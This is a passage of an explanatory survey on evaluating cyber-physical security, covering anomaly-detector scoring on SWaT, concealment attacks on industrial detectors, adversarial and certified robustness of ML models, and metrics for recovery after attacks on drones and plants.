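To test how much these differences matter in practice, Lamberts and colleagues ran five detectors on SWaT, along with a sixth that raised an alarm at random on half of all steps. TABOR, PASAD and Seq2SeqNN learn patterns in the readings, Invariant looks for violations of rules that always held during normal operation, and SIMPLE only checks whether readings stay within basic limits.

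| Score | Result on SWaT |
|---|---|
| Recall for each step | Seq2SeqNN is far behind the other detectors |
| eTaPR recall | Seq2SeqNN is among the best |
| F1 | TABOR and SIMPLE are almost equal |
| F0.1 | TABOR is ahead of SIMPLE |
| eTaPR F1 | SIMPLE is the best |
| Affiliation F1 | Random alarms beat PASAD and TABOR |

Seq2SeqNN detected most of the attacks but scored badly on ordinary recall because it missed the ten-hour one. Invariant came first on many metrics, but when Lamberts and colleagues plotted the alarms over time, they judged it the least usable detector because it raised so many short false alarms. Only the eTaPR scores reflected this.

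By contrast, almost every metric ranked five other detectors in the same order on Morris-Gas, a recording of network traffic from a miniature gas pipeline. Each attack in that dataset alters individual packets, which have their own labels, so the length and timing of attacks hardly matter. The disagreement on SWaT therefore comes from how the metrics treat time, and a ranking based on one metric is safer for detectors that classify packets than for those that monitor a physical process.

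Lamberts and colleagues recommend reporting several metrics and plotting the alarms. They also suggest publishing the raw alarms, which would let other researchers calculate any score they need.

### Scoring in 2026

Practice is still mixed. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), a review from October, describes point-adjusted F1 as severely inflated, but some papers published this year continue to use it. Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, report it alongside two stricter scores, which makes the difference easy to see. These are their results for five of the eight detectors they tested on SWaT:

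| Detector | Point-adjusted F1 | Adjusted F1, delay limit of 5 steps | Event-level F1, delay limit of 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.973 | 0.865 | 0.136 |
| OLS | 0.971 | 0.819 | 0.155 |
| KANAD | 0.931 | 0.426 | 0.005 |
| CATCH | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.047 |
| Autoformer | 0.852 | 0.263 | 0.007 |

The simple linear models RRR and OLS outperformed the neural networks on all three scores. The other models' ranks depend on the score. KANAD drops from third of eight on the first score to sixth on the last, and Autoformer rises from last to fourth.

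The event-level scores are low for every detector. Even if RRR had found all the attacks in time, an F1 of 0.136 would mean about 13 false alarms for every true one, which a reader could not tell from the 0.973 alone.

Shi and colleagues evaluated five detectors without point adjustment. They converted the detectors' residuals into a common anomaly score, then set the threshold so that 1% of the normal training data would exceed it. On SWaT's test data, between 78% and 80% of normal steps exceeded the threshold for four of the five detectors. Two of those four, GDN and NSIBF, ranked attack steps above normal ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.814 and 0.836, but scores for normal steps were so much higher than in training that the alarm would have sounded most of the time.

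A threshold that adjusted to recent scores worked fairly well for NSIBF, giving a recall of 71.1% with false alarms on 3.3% of normal steps. The same method gave GDN a recall of only 16.4%, with false alarms on 10.4% of normal steps. Two detectors with similar AUCs can therefore differ greatly in how many attacks they catch and how many false alarms they raise.

Papers also disagree somewhat over which of the newer scores to trust. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* favours modified affiliation scores and the volume under the surface (VUS), which averages the area under a curve over different tolerances for the timing of alarms. One version of VUS uses the AUC curve and another uses precision and recall. Lyu tested both versions and the original affiliation F1 by measuring how often random alarms reached 90% of the best real detector's score.

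| Score | One random attempt | Best of 41 random attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% of recordings | 98% |
| VUS, AUC version | 4% | 60% |
| VUS, precision and recall version | 2% | 8% |

All three scores are reasonably safe if researchers report a single run. If they try many versions of a detector and report only the best, the score based on precision and recall is much harder to inflate than the other two, because random alarms can't easily be precise when anomalies are rare. The median recording in Lyu's test was 0.34% anomalous. The test did not include SWaT, where random alarms would score higher because attacks make up 12% of the test data.

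### When the attacker hides from the detector

Recorded attacks don't adapt to the detector being tested. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) measured what happens when an attacker also falsifies the readings that the detector receives. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings, and it raised an alarm when it reproduced new ones badly.

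The detector was tested on rebuilt BATADAL attacks, because some of the original data already contained concealment, and on WADI, which has 82 sensors and 15 attacks on a physical testbed. Before any concealment, the detector had 90% precision and 60% recall on BATADAL, and 77% precision and 68% recall on WADI. The F1 was 0.72 on both.

The study compares three kinds of attacker. One replays normal readings from an earlier day. The white-box attacker can check whether altered readings would pass the detector. The black-box attacker can't, but has observed the plant's normal readings. If the attacker could change every reading, recall fell as follows:

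| Recall | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Replay was at least as effective as the other methods, although it required no knowledge of the detector and no computation. The attacker changed only what the monitoring system received, so the physical attack didn't have to be weaker.

The change would lower accuracy much less than F1. The detector's original scores on BATADAL imply that about 15% of the time steps belonged to attacks. If recall falls from 60% to 14% and the false alarms stay the same, accuracy drops only from 93% to 86%, while F1 drops from 0.72 to 0.23.

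Erba and colleagues calculated recall from individual time steps during the attacks, so a recall of 14% could mean that the detector still raised a few alarms in each of the 14 attacks. In that case, its point-adjusted recall would be 100%, and the operator would have had a warning every time. It could also mean that the detector found two attacks and missed twelve. The share of attacks found, and the detection latency for each, would show whether the concealment had kept the operator from being warned in time.

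### Controlling only some of the sensors

Few attackers could change every reading. Erba and colleagues therefore tested an attacker who controlled only the sensors connected to one of the plant's controllers:

| Recall | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, one controller | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, one controller | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

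Replay lost most of its effect on WADI because the replayed readings no longer matched those from sensors the attacker didn't control, and the detector detected the mismatch. The white-box attack accounted for the relations between sensors and remained nearly as effective as with full control. According to the study, changing 4 of WADI's 82 sensors reduced recall to 0.12.

In another test on BATADAL, Erba and colleagues varied the number of sensors the attacker controlled. Replay raised recall above its original level until the attacker controlled 40 of the 43 variables, so an incomplete replay made the attack easier to detect. They conclude that replay needs control of about 95% of the readings. However, replay cut recall from 0.60 to 0.36 in their result for one controller on BATADAL, which suggests that its success also depends on which sensors the attacker controls.

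Limiting what the attacker could observe made less difference. When the black-box attacker could observe only the sensors of the controller they had taken over, recall was 0.39 on BATADAL and 0.45 on WADI, compared with 0.34 and 0.36 when they could observe the whole plant.

### Why old recordings don't predict this

A detector's score on a recording measures how unusual the recorded attacks look to the detector. An attacker can lower recall by falsifying readings so that an attack looks more normal. How far recall falls depends on which readings the attacker can falsify and how well the detector checks them against the rest, and the original score measures neither.

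In the study's comparison of three detectors on BATADAL, higher recall without concealment did not mean better resistance to concealment. A detector based on an LSTM, a neural network that processes sequences, had a recall of 0.63 without concealment, slightly higher than the autoencoder's 0.60, but the black-box attack was more effective against the LSTM. A detector based on a convolutional network had the highest recall without concealment, 0.67, but was about as vulnerable as the autoencoder.

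Which dataset gives the higher recall also depends on the attack. The autoencoder's original recall was higher on WADI than on BATADAL. It was lower on WADI under the white-box attack with full control, and higher again under the black-box attack.

Recall under concealment is measured against particular attacks, and a better attack could lower it further. It is most informative when plotted against the number of sensors the attacker controls. An operator could use this curve to decide which readings to authenticate first. For example, if securing one controller's link kept recall at 0.60 instead of 0.34, that would probably help more than a new detector that gained a few points of F1 on the original recording.

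## Measuring the robustness of a defended model

Measured robustness is a model's performance against the attacks someone tried, and recall under concealment is one example. It is an upper bound on worst-case performance, because an untried attack may do more damage. Certified robustness is a lower bound on performance, proven to hold for every attack within stated limits.

Suppose a classifier reads 80 of 100 road signs correctly. The strongest attack anyone has tried within some limit cuts this to 72, and a proof guarantees that at least 60 will stay correct under any attack within the same limit. The number of signs read correctly under the worst possible attack is therefore between 60 and 72. Better attacks can lower the upper figure, and better proofs can raise the lower one.

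### Why weak tests make defences look strong

Many white-box attacks use the model's gradient, which shows how to change the input to increase the model's error fastest. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes the gradient less useful to an attacker without removing the inputs that fool the model. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values, a tiny change usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. It then doesn't show how to change the input, although a slightly larger change might still fool the model. An adaptive attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding weren't there, or use an attack that needs no gradient.

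*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews how often such problems have misled researchers. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. A later attack did better than AutoAttack against 16 of 20 defences.

Defences that use randomness are especially easy to overrate. Diffusion purification, for example, adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise, ideally along with the attacker's perturbation. Early tests purified each image once and calculated the gradients incorrectly. According to Talluri, the defence collapsed when researchers corrected the gradients and sampled the randomness properly. Testing each image only once can also understate the risk from an attacker who tries repeatedly.

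*AUTO-ART* also presents a testing tool of the same name, which Talluri tried on ten image classifiers trained to resist small changes to every pixel, as measured by the L∞ norm. Under attacks limited by several norms, average accuracy was 12.3 points below the L∞ score, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. The paper's abstract describes the 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case, but that gap is 11.2 points. The models classify small photographs of animals and vehicles, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a cyber-physical system such as a water plant.

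Accuracy under the norm that lowers it most can still overstate a model's robustness, because different attacks may fool the model on different inputs. Suppose a model classifies 60, 65 and 70 of 100 inputs correctly under three attacks, but only 40 inputs correctly under all three. Its average accuracy is 65% and its lowest is 60%, but an attacker who can choose the attack for each input reduces its accuracy to 40%.

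Some of the tool's measures share the weaknesses that the paper criticises. Its overall security score is 0.4 × accuracy + 0.4 × (1 − average ASR) + 0.2 × certified robustness. A model that resists four attacks 90% of the time and always fails against a fifth has an average ASR of 28%, so it scores better than a model with an ASR of 30% against all five. The main check for gradient masking flags a model if its average gradient at the test inputs is larger than 0.1. That seems backwards for defences that flatten the gradient, because their average gradient would be close to zero and they would pass.

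The tool also computes an index of robustness from the distances between the model's internal representations of different classes. The index takes about 12 seconds of computing per model instead of 360, and it ranked 42 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as AutoAttack. It is therefore useful for choosing which models to test first. But it involves no attack and no proof, so it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness.

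### What an adequate test reports

A reader can judge a measured score only if the paper reports most of the following:

- the threat model, including the norm and the largest perturbation allowed
- results for an adaptive attack on the whole system, defence included
- results for at least one attack that doesn't use gradients
- for random defences, the number of random draws per input
- results at increasing effort, up to the point where more steps or restarts stop helping the attacker
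- the share of inputs that survive every attack, as well as the score for each one
- performance without an attack, and what the defence costs to run

Two simple checks can expose a broken attack. The first is to let the attacker change the image without limit, so that they could even replace a STOP sign with a photograph of a tree. If the model still scores well, the attack must be failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. The second is to compare attackers with different levels of access. An attacker with full knowledge of the model should do at least as well as one who can only query it. If they do worse, the gradient is probably misleading.

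### Scores that reward the wrong thing

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, includes tests of nine defences against eight attacks on image classifiers. Every defence lowered accuracy on normal images, and none improved accuracy against all the attacks. Some of the defences only make the model's output less informative, for instance by rounding its confidence scores. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the final label, still fooled the models consistently.

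The failure rate is one of two scores in these tests that could mislead a reader. Meyers defines it as wrong answers divided by computing time, so that it can be compared with safety standards that limit failures per hour. If a model makes 50 errors in 10 seconds, its failure rate is 5 per second. A defence that prevents none of those errors but doubles the computing time lowers the rate to 2.5 per second. Meyers found that the defences' modest improvements in failure rate came largely from slower computation.

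Accuracy can mislead when a defence refuses to answer because the model's confidence is low. In tests that left refusals out of the accuracy calculation, this defence came out as the most accurate. If a model refuses to classify 40 of 100 signs and gets 54 of the other 60 right, its accuracy without the refusals is 90%, but a car would have read only 54 of the 100 signs correctly. Refusing is a sensible defence if something else can take over, such as a human driver, so the share of refusals should be reported with the accuracy.

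Meyers also proposes comparing the time it takes to train a model with the time it survives under attack. If training takes much longer, the attacker has the advantage. In one experiment, an attacker could spend a few cents to compromise models that cost several dollars to train. The ratio is a reasonable way to reject bad designs early, but faster training also improves it, even if the model is just as easy to fool.

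### A defence for sensor data

*LogiC-Diff* (September 2026) is a defence for models that forecast sensor readings. It repairs the input before the forecast and refines the forecast afterwards, using a diffusion model in both steps. It guides the repairs with rules about how the readings should behave, such as limits on how quickly a value may change. The main test used hourly traffic and air-quality data from Los Angeles to predict six hours of readings from the previous 24.

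The table shows mean squared error on data scaled by each sensor's standard deviation. In the dropout attack, every sensor loses 20 of its 24 readings. In the replay attack, the first 12 hours of readings replace the last 12.

| Attack | No defence | *LogiC-Diff* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| Dropout | 0.469 | 0.246 |
| Replay | 0.538 | 0.207 |
| Adaptive, using similar rules to the defence's | 0.322 | 0.201 |
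| Adaptive, using gradients through the repair steps | 0.355 | 0.238 |

The defence barely reduces accuracy when there is no attack and helps a great deal against replay. Squaring the errors makes the improvement look larger, since the squared error under replay falls by 62% but its square root, which gives the typical size of an error, falls by only 38%.

The adaptive results are good by the standards of the field, and *LogiC-Diff* had the lowest error of the defences compared. The large caveat is that the defence had information it would lack in use. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers set the limits for repairing each input from that input's values before the attack, and a real plant under attack doesn't have those true readings. The last two rows also come from different samples, of 1,000 and 150 inputs, so they don't show which adaptive attack is stronger.

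The effect of a query-only attack on *LogiC-Diff* was also still increasing when the test ended, with the error rising from 0.172 after 273 steps to 0.183 after 1,000.

The same study shows that measured robustness depends heavily on the choice of attacks. The researchers trained some models on one physical attack and tested them on the other. Under replay, the best model hardened by ordinary adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data, had an error of about 0.58, worse than the 0.54 with no defence. *LogiC-Diff* had an error of 0.275, higher than the 0.207 in the main test but still far lower than with no defence.

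### A certificate for one answer

Randomised smoothing certifies a classifier by adding random noise to many copies of an input, running the model on each copy and returning the most common answer. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so most of the answers can't change.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and p a lower bound on the probability of the top answer. If an attacker changes the input by a distance R in the L2 norm, the probability of that answer is still at least:

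Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer can't change while this probability is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. More noise doesn't always increase the radius, because it also lowers p. If σ = 0.5 lowered p to 0.7, the radius would fall to 0.5 × 0.52, or 0.26.

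A certified L2 radius of 0.32 offers almost no guarantee against a sticker. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a black sticker covers 20 by 20 white pixels, each with three colour values. The sticker changes 1,200 values by 1, so its L2 size is √1,200, or about 34.6, which is more than 100 times the certified radius. To stay within that radius, the sticker would have to change each value by less than 0.01 on average, which is too little to notice or to print reliably.

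The size of the sensor bias that a certificate covers depends on how many readings the model uses. Suppose the water-tank model takes the last 16 level readings, on a scale where 1 means 10 cm. The certified L2 radius of 0.32 covers an error of 3.2 cm in one reading. If all 16 readings are wrong by the same amount, the L2 size of the error is four times the error in each reading, so the certificate covers a bias of only 0.8 cm, far below the 12 cm bias that makes the tank overflow.

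The certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, not that it's right. Papers therefore often report certified accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, and because p is estimated from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, such as 99%.

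Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in their position paper *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users may expect more from the word "guaranteed" than a certificate can provide. The tools that produce the proofs can also be wrong. Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

### Lower bounds on a controller's reward

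A controller makes many decisions in a row, so certifying each one separately may not guarantee much about the whole run. For controllers that learn by trial and error, researchers instead certify the return, which is the total reward over a run. They add noise to every observation and run the controller many times in simulation. The formula above then gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching any given return.

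For example, suppose each run earns either 100 or 200 points, and 90% of noisy runs earn 200, for an average of 190. If the attacker's budget equals the noise's standard deviation (R = σ), the chance of earning 200 could fall to Φ(1.28 − 1), or 61%. The certified average is then 100 + 0.61 × 100, or 161, before any allowance for sampling error. Under this certificate, up to 39% of runs could still earn only 100, which might mean a crash.

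In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) developed a training method that aims to enlarge the certified radius. They compared it with ordinary training on noisy observations, using 10,000 runs for each certificate. One of their tasks was CartPole, in which a controller moves a cart to keep a pole upright and can earn up to 200 points. On a version where the controller sees the last five observations, the new method doubled the certified return for attack budgets from 0.2 to 1.0, with noise of 0.4. Without noise or attacks, its controller scored 195.8, compared with 199.5 for ordinary training.

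They also attacked the controllers directly, in 1,000 runs per setting. The measured returns were higher than the certified ones, as they should be. The gap is partly because the attacks used their budget from the start of a run instead of saving it for the most damaging moments. In simulated motorway driving, controllers with ordinary training did much worse at budgets of 0.4 and above, while those trained on noise with the new method were unaffected.

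The budget in these certificates covers the whole run. If a sensor is off by the same amount at each of 200 steps, a budget of 1.0 allows an error of only 1/√200, or about 0.07, per step. A certificate that covers large errors in a brief attack can therefore cover only a small lasting sensor bias.

A certified average can also hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that penalises uneven results:

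(1/β) × log E[exp(β × return)], with β below zero

With β = −0.05, a controller that always earns 190 scores 190. One that earns 200 in 90% of runs and 100 in the rest has the same average but scores only 145. Li, Panda and Xiang found that controllers trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially for large attack budgets, but too much caution lowered the bounds again. Their derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation, so it's harder to apply to a sensor that stays compromised.

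### Proving that a closed loop stays safe

A reachability proof is about physical states rather than rewards. *Closing the Loop* (2026) lists what such a proof needs for a system with a neural-network controller: the possible starting states, the equations of the process, the allowed perturbations, the length of time covered and the unsafe states at each step. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the usual method, which is to calculate a region guaranteed to contain every possible next state, repeat this from the new region, and check whether any region overlaps the unsafe states.

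Suppose the water tank's pump runs whenever the level reading is below 70 cm, and an attacker can falsify each reading by up to 3 cm. The water rises 2 cm a minute with the pump on and falls 1 cm a minute with it off. The controller takes one reading a minute, and the level starts between 58 and 60 cm.

| Minute | Range certain to contain the level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 58–60 cm |
| 2 | 62–64 cm |
| 4 | 66–68 cm |
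| 6 | 66–72 cm |
| 8 | 66–75 cm |
| 9 | 66–75 cm |

The range stops growing at 75 cm. At a true level of 73 cm or more, the pump turns off because even a reading 3 cm too low is at least 70 cm. Just below 73 cm, the pump may run for one more minute and add 2 cm. The tank therefore can't overflow its 80 cm rim, whatever false readings the attacker chooses. The same calculation rules out overflow for errors of up to 8 cm. With an error of 12 cm, the pump can keep running after the water reaches the rim, so safety can't be proved.

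This guarantee is much more useful than a radius of 0.32, because the limit applies to each reading separately and the conclusion is about whether water ends up on the floor. But it depends on its assumptions, and the proof no longer applies if the attacker can also switch on the pump directly or if a second inlet opens.

When the controller is a neural network, verification software usually has to replace the exact set of reachable states with a larger region that contains it, such as an ellipsoid. The extra margin can grow with each step until the region includes unsafe states that the system can't reach, so a failed proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe. Tighter regions reduce this problem but take longer to calculate.

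### What a defence costs

An evaluation of a defence should report how much the defence reduces accuracy and how much delay and computation it adds. In the *LogiC-Diff* experiments, one form of adversarial training raised the error without an attack from 0.154 to 0.172, and another raised it to 0.200. The two repair networks in *LogiC-Diff* add only about 100,000 parameters to a model of about 2 million, although a parameter count doesn't measure how long the repairs take.

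Whether a defence's added delay is dangerous depends on the system. A smoothed sign detector that processes 100 noisy copies of each photograph one after another, at 5 milliseconds each, takes half a second. A car at 25 mph travels 5.6 metres in that time, more than half the distance it needs for hard braking. The same delay makes no difference to an hourly traffic forecast. Processing the copies in parallel shortens the delay but requires more hardware.

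Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of inputs is under attack, the average error is:

(1 − q) × error without attack + q × error under attack

Two of the defences tested alongside *LogiC-Diff* rank differently with and without an attack. Diffusion purification had a lower error than adversarial training without an attack (0.157 compared with 0.172), but a higher one under a strong gradient-based attack (0.300 compared with 0.226).

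| Share of inputs under attack | Purification | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.157 | 0.172 |
| 1% | 0.158 | 0.173 |
| 17% | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 50% | 0.229 | 0.199 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.226 |

Purification is better if fewer than about 17% of inputs are under attack, and adversarial training is better above that. Few systems are attacked that often, which seems to favour purification if all errors do equal harm. However, errors during an attack may do more harm than ordinary ones, since the attacker can choose the moment when a wrong forecast matters most. If they do ten times as much harm, the break-even point drops from 17% to 2%.

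## Measuring recovery after an attack

Some attacks succeed despite a hardened model, and the system then has to return to safe operation, often while the attacker is still active. Resilience is the ability to keep working through such a disruption and get back to normal afterwards. Researchers have studied recovery much less than detection. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found only 30 papers on it in leading conferences and journals from 2014 to 2023.

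One definition of recovery is a procedure that starts when the physical state fails a stated condition, such as "parked on the hard shoulder", and aims to bring about a later state that meets it. An optional second aim is to keep meeting the condition for some time. If a water level returns to its normal range but then passes out the other side, it has achieved only the first aim.

### When an alarm isn't enough

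The owner of an office computer can usually switch it off during an attack, but a drone in flight has to land somewhere. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) points out that landing at once may put the drone on dangerous ground or in the attacker's hands. Landing areas chosen before the flight may no longer be safe when the drone needs them. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that has to choose among four rooftops, two of them crowded with people.

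The estimate of the system's state may also be wrong by the time recovery begins. Suppose an attacker has made the water tank's readings 12 cm too low before the alarm sounds. If the plant then switches to a virtual sensor that starts from the last reading, the virtual sensor's estimate is also 12 cm too low, and the tank still overflows.

One solution is to calculate the present state from stored readings. This only works if the readings are from before the attack. In the drone and rover tests by Dash and colleagues, stealthy GPS attacks went undetected for up to 15 to 18 seconds, so the system had to store at least that much history.

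Calculating a system's state forward from good readings can also fail. In one experiment, the recovery method LQR-O stopped using every sensor on a drone, although the attacker had falsified only the GPS and the accelerometer. The method underestimated the drone's height and made it climb to 18 metres instead of 10. During a second attack, the drone landed 15 metres from its destination.

### Depth, time and area

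Researchers usually plot performance over time and take measurements from the curve. *Causal resilience curves* (2023) sorts these into magnitude, duration, integral and rate. The greatest deviation is the largest gap between normal and actual performance, and the time to recover is how long the system takes to get back to normal. The accumulated loss is the area between the two curves:

loss = ∫ (normal performance − actual performance) dt

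Suppose an attack reduces the flow from a cooling pump. With defence A, the flow falls to 40% of normal for 20 seconds and then returns steadily to normal over 30 seconds. The loss is 0.6 × 20 + ½ × 0.6 × 30, or 21 performance-seconds, which is equivalent to 21 seconds with no flow. With defence B, the flow falls to 20% of normal for 15 seconds and then recovers immediately, so the loss is 0.8 × 15, or 12 performance-seconds.

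| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest deviation | 60 points | 80 points |
| Time to recover fully | 50 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Accumulated loss | 21 performance-seconds | 12 performance-seconds |
| Time until flow is back to 50% | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |

B is better on every measure except the greatest deviation, but that measure could rule it out. Only A is acceptable if the equipment fails whenever the flow drops below 30%, whereas B is the only acceptable choice if the equipment can tolerate a low flow for 20 seconds and then needs at least 50%.

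The system does not relapse under either defence in this example, but real systems can. *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Rimawi, 2025) therefore measured both the speed and steadiness of recovery for a robot that learns to sort objects from human demonstrations. Adding software agents to choose the recovery actions shortened recovery and reduced swings between acceptable and unacceptable performance. It also raised carbon dioxide emissions because the agents needed more computing power.

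### Resilience as a single number

*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) defines resilience as average performance over a mission. In a 100-second mission, A would score 79% and B 88%. In a 1,000-second mission with the same attack, they would score 97.9% and 98.8%, so any defence gets a high score if the mission is long enough.

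Ellis and colleagues connected real vehicle control units to a simulated military vehicle and imitated malware that kept the engine's cooling fan running. The fan used about a quarter of the torque available to the wheels. Repairing the fan controller by reinstalling its software took it offline for 20 seconds. The attack reduced the area under the fuel-efficiency curve by 10.76% when it began at 283 seconds and by 11.42% when it began at 619 seconds. These percentages cover only the period in which the attack had an effect. If that period were 100 seconds of the 800-second run, an 11% loss would be about 1.4% over the whole run.

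For missions with several objectives, the overall score is based on the root mean square, which can favour uneven results. If two objectives are equally important, a vehicle that fully achieves one and completely fails at the other scores 0.71, while a vehicle that achieves 70% of both scores 0.70. If the objectives are to reach the destination and to avoid pedestrians, the second vehicle may not be good enough either, but the overall score does not show that the first failed completely at one of them.

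In *How Stable Is a PNT Resilience Score?*, Baweja (2026) tested single scores on seven simulated designs for navigation and timing systems. One score was a level set by a design's weakest category. The most diverse design got level 3 under jamming, level 2 when an attacker rebroadcast genuine satellite signals, and level 0 with no attack, because it then had no recovery to demonstrate. With no attack, a score that averaged the categories ranked a basic receiver second of the seven because its specification listed every recommended protection. Yet the receiver's errors were unbounded in all four attack scenarios. Baweja recommends reporting each category separately for each threat.

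### The Tennessee Eastman tests

The Tennessee Eastman process is a simulated chemical plant that engineers use to test controllers. Segovia, Rubio-Hernan and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber-Resilience Evaluation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, used a simplified version to test resilience metrics. The reactor's normal pressure is 2,700 kilopascals (kPa), and its allowed range is 2,000 to 3,000. An attacker manipulated the feed and purge valves for 30 time steps before the defence took effect. These are the results for the strongest attack in each direction:

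| | Pressure pushed up | Pressure pushed down |
|---|---|---|
| Time to recover | 126 steps | 491 steps |
| Greatest deviation | 182 kPa | 293 kPa |
| Accumulated loss | 13,640 kPa-steps | 66,327 kPa-steps |
| Margin left before the limit | 118 kPa | 407 kPa |

The downward attack looks worse on all three recovery measures, but the upward attack came much closer to a limit. That limit was also the more important one, since the plant has to shut down above 3,000 kPa.

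The weakest upward attack had a recovery time of zero, although its accumulated loss was 442. Engineers often treat a process as settled when it is within 2% of its target, which here means within 54 kPa. The attack moved the pressure by 44 kPa, so by that rule the pressure never left its normal state.

Segovia and colleagues also calculated a worst case from the plant's equations. For upward attacks, this gave a deviation of 188 kPa, close to the simulated 182 kPa, but a recovery time of 1,623 steps, 13 times the simulated figure. The calculation is therefore a much better guide to how far the pressure might move than to how long it would take to return.

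The paper defines its overall score as 1 minus the ratio of the accumulated loss to the width of the allowed range times the total time. For the strongest upward attack, this gives 1 − 13,640/(1,000 × 156), or 91.3%. The calculated worst case has a larger deviation, a longer recovery and over nine times the loss, yet it scores 92.2%, because a longer recovery also increases the divisor. The paper's printed percentages, all above 98%, don't follow from this formula.

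### Recovering before a deadline

A more useful idea in the same paper is to calculate the safety deadline, which is the longest time the system can withstand an attack before it leaves its allowed range. Detection and response together must take less time than this.

In the water tank, the deadline is five minutes from the moment the level reaches 70 cm with the pump still running. Suppose one defence always stops the pump after four minutes. Another stops it after one minute in nine attacks out of ten and after 12 minutes in the tenth. The second is faster on average, at 2.1 minutes, but the tank overflows in one attack out of ten. Studies should therefore report both the average time and the share of attacks in which the system recovered before the deadline.

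Papers that report time to recovery should specify when they start measuring it. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) measures it from the moment of detection. If a detector takes 16 seconds to detect an attack and the drone recovers 5 seconds later, the time to recovery is 5 seconds by this definition, even though the drone was in danger for 21 seconds.

### Tests on drones and ground vehicles

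Dash and colleagues designed DeLorean, a recovery method that works out which sensors the attacker has falsified and replaces only their readings. They compared it with earlier methods on a simulated drone and a simulated rover, running 100 missions per vehicle for each method. A mission succeeded if the vehicle finished within 10 metres of its destination without crashing or stalling.

| Types of sensor attacked | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
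|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% |

PID-Piper, which relies on a learned model of the vehicle, did better than LQR-O when the attacker falsified readings from one type of sensor but far worse with two. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) points out more generally that a single performance curve shows the outcome of one event, not a system's overall capacity to cope.

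Completion rates also leave out delays and how missions fail. When one type of sensor was attacked, LQR-O made missions 14.5% longer and DeLorean made them 2.4% longer. When two types were attacked, PID-Piper crashed in 64% of missions, while LQR-O never crashed and its failed missions either missed the destination or stalled. On four real vehicles, DeLorean completed 92% to 94% of missions on average and never crashed.

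DeLorean did much worse in the later *SpecGuard* study, from the same laboratory, succeeding in about 46% of missions. SpecGuard, a controller that learns to recover while obeying rules on things like altitude and distance from obstacles, succeeded in 92.1%. The test ran 1,200 simulated missions per method, required vehicles to finish within 5 metres of their destination, and included obstacles, which the DeLorean study had assumed were absent. The obstacles probably mattered more than the tighter margin, since 81% of DeLorean's failures were collisions, or about 44% of all its missions. SpecGuard had no collisions, even when it failed to reach the destination.

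SpecGuard can count a mission as successful even if the vehicle breaks a rule. The study reports violations separately, as the share of the attacker's intended violations that occurred, which was 13.5%. If each attack aimed at one violation, at least 5.6% of missions counted as successful recoveries even though the vehicle had broken a rule. In 20 missions on a real drone and 20 on a real rover, the success rates were 90% and 100% respectively, with no collisions and delays of about 6% to 7%.

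As in the robot tests, a vehicle's drift doesn't always predict mission success. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared two learned controllers, ARMOR and RARL, on a simulated drone under GPS attack. Both drifted 0.1 metres on average and never crashed, but ARMOR completed 87% of missions and RARL 82%. Drift was measured only during the attack, while success depends on where the drone finishes, so the difference may come from what happened after the attack. Under GPS attacks that built up slowly, RARL crashed in 18.4% of missions and ARMOR in none.

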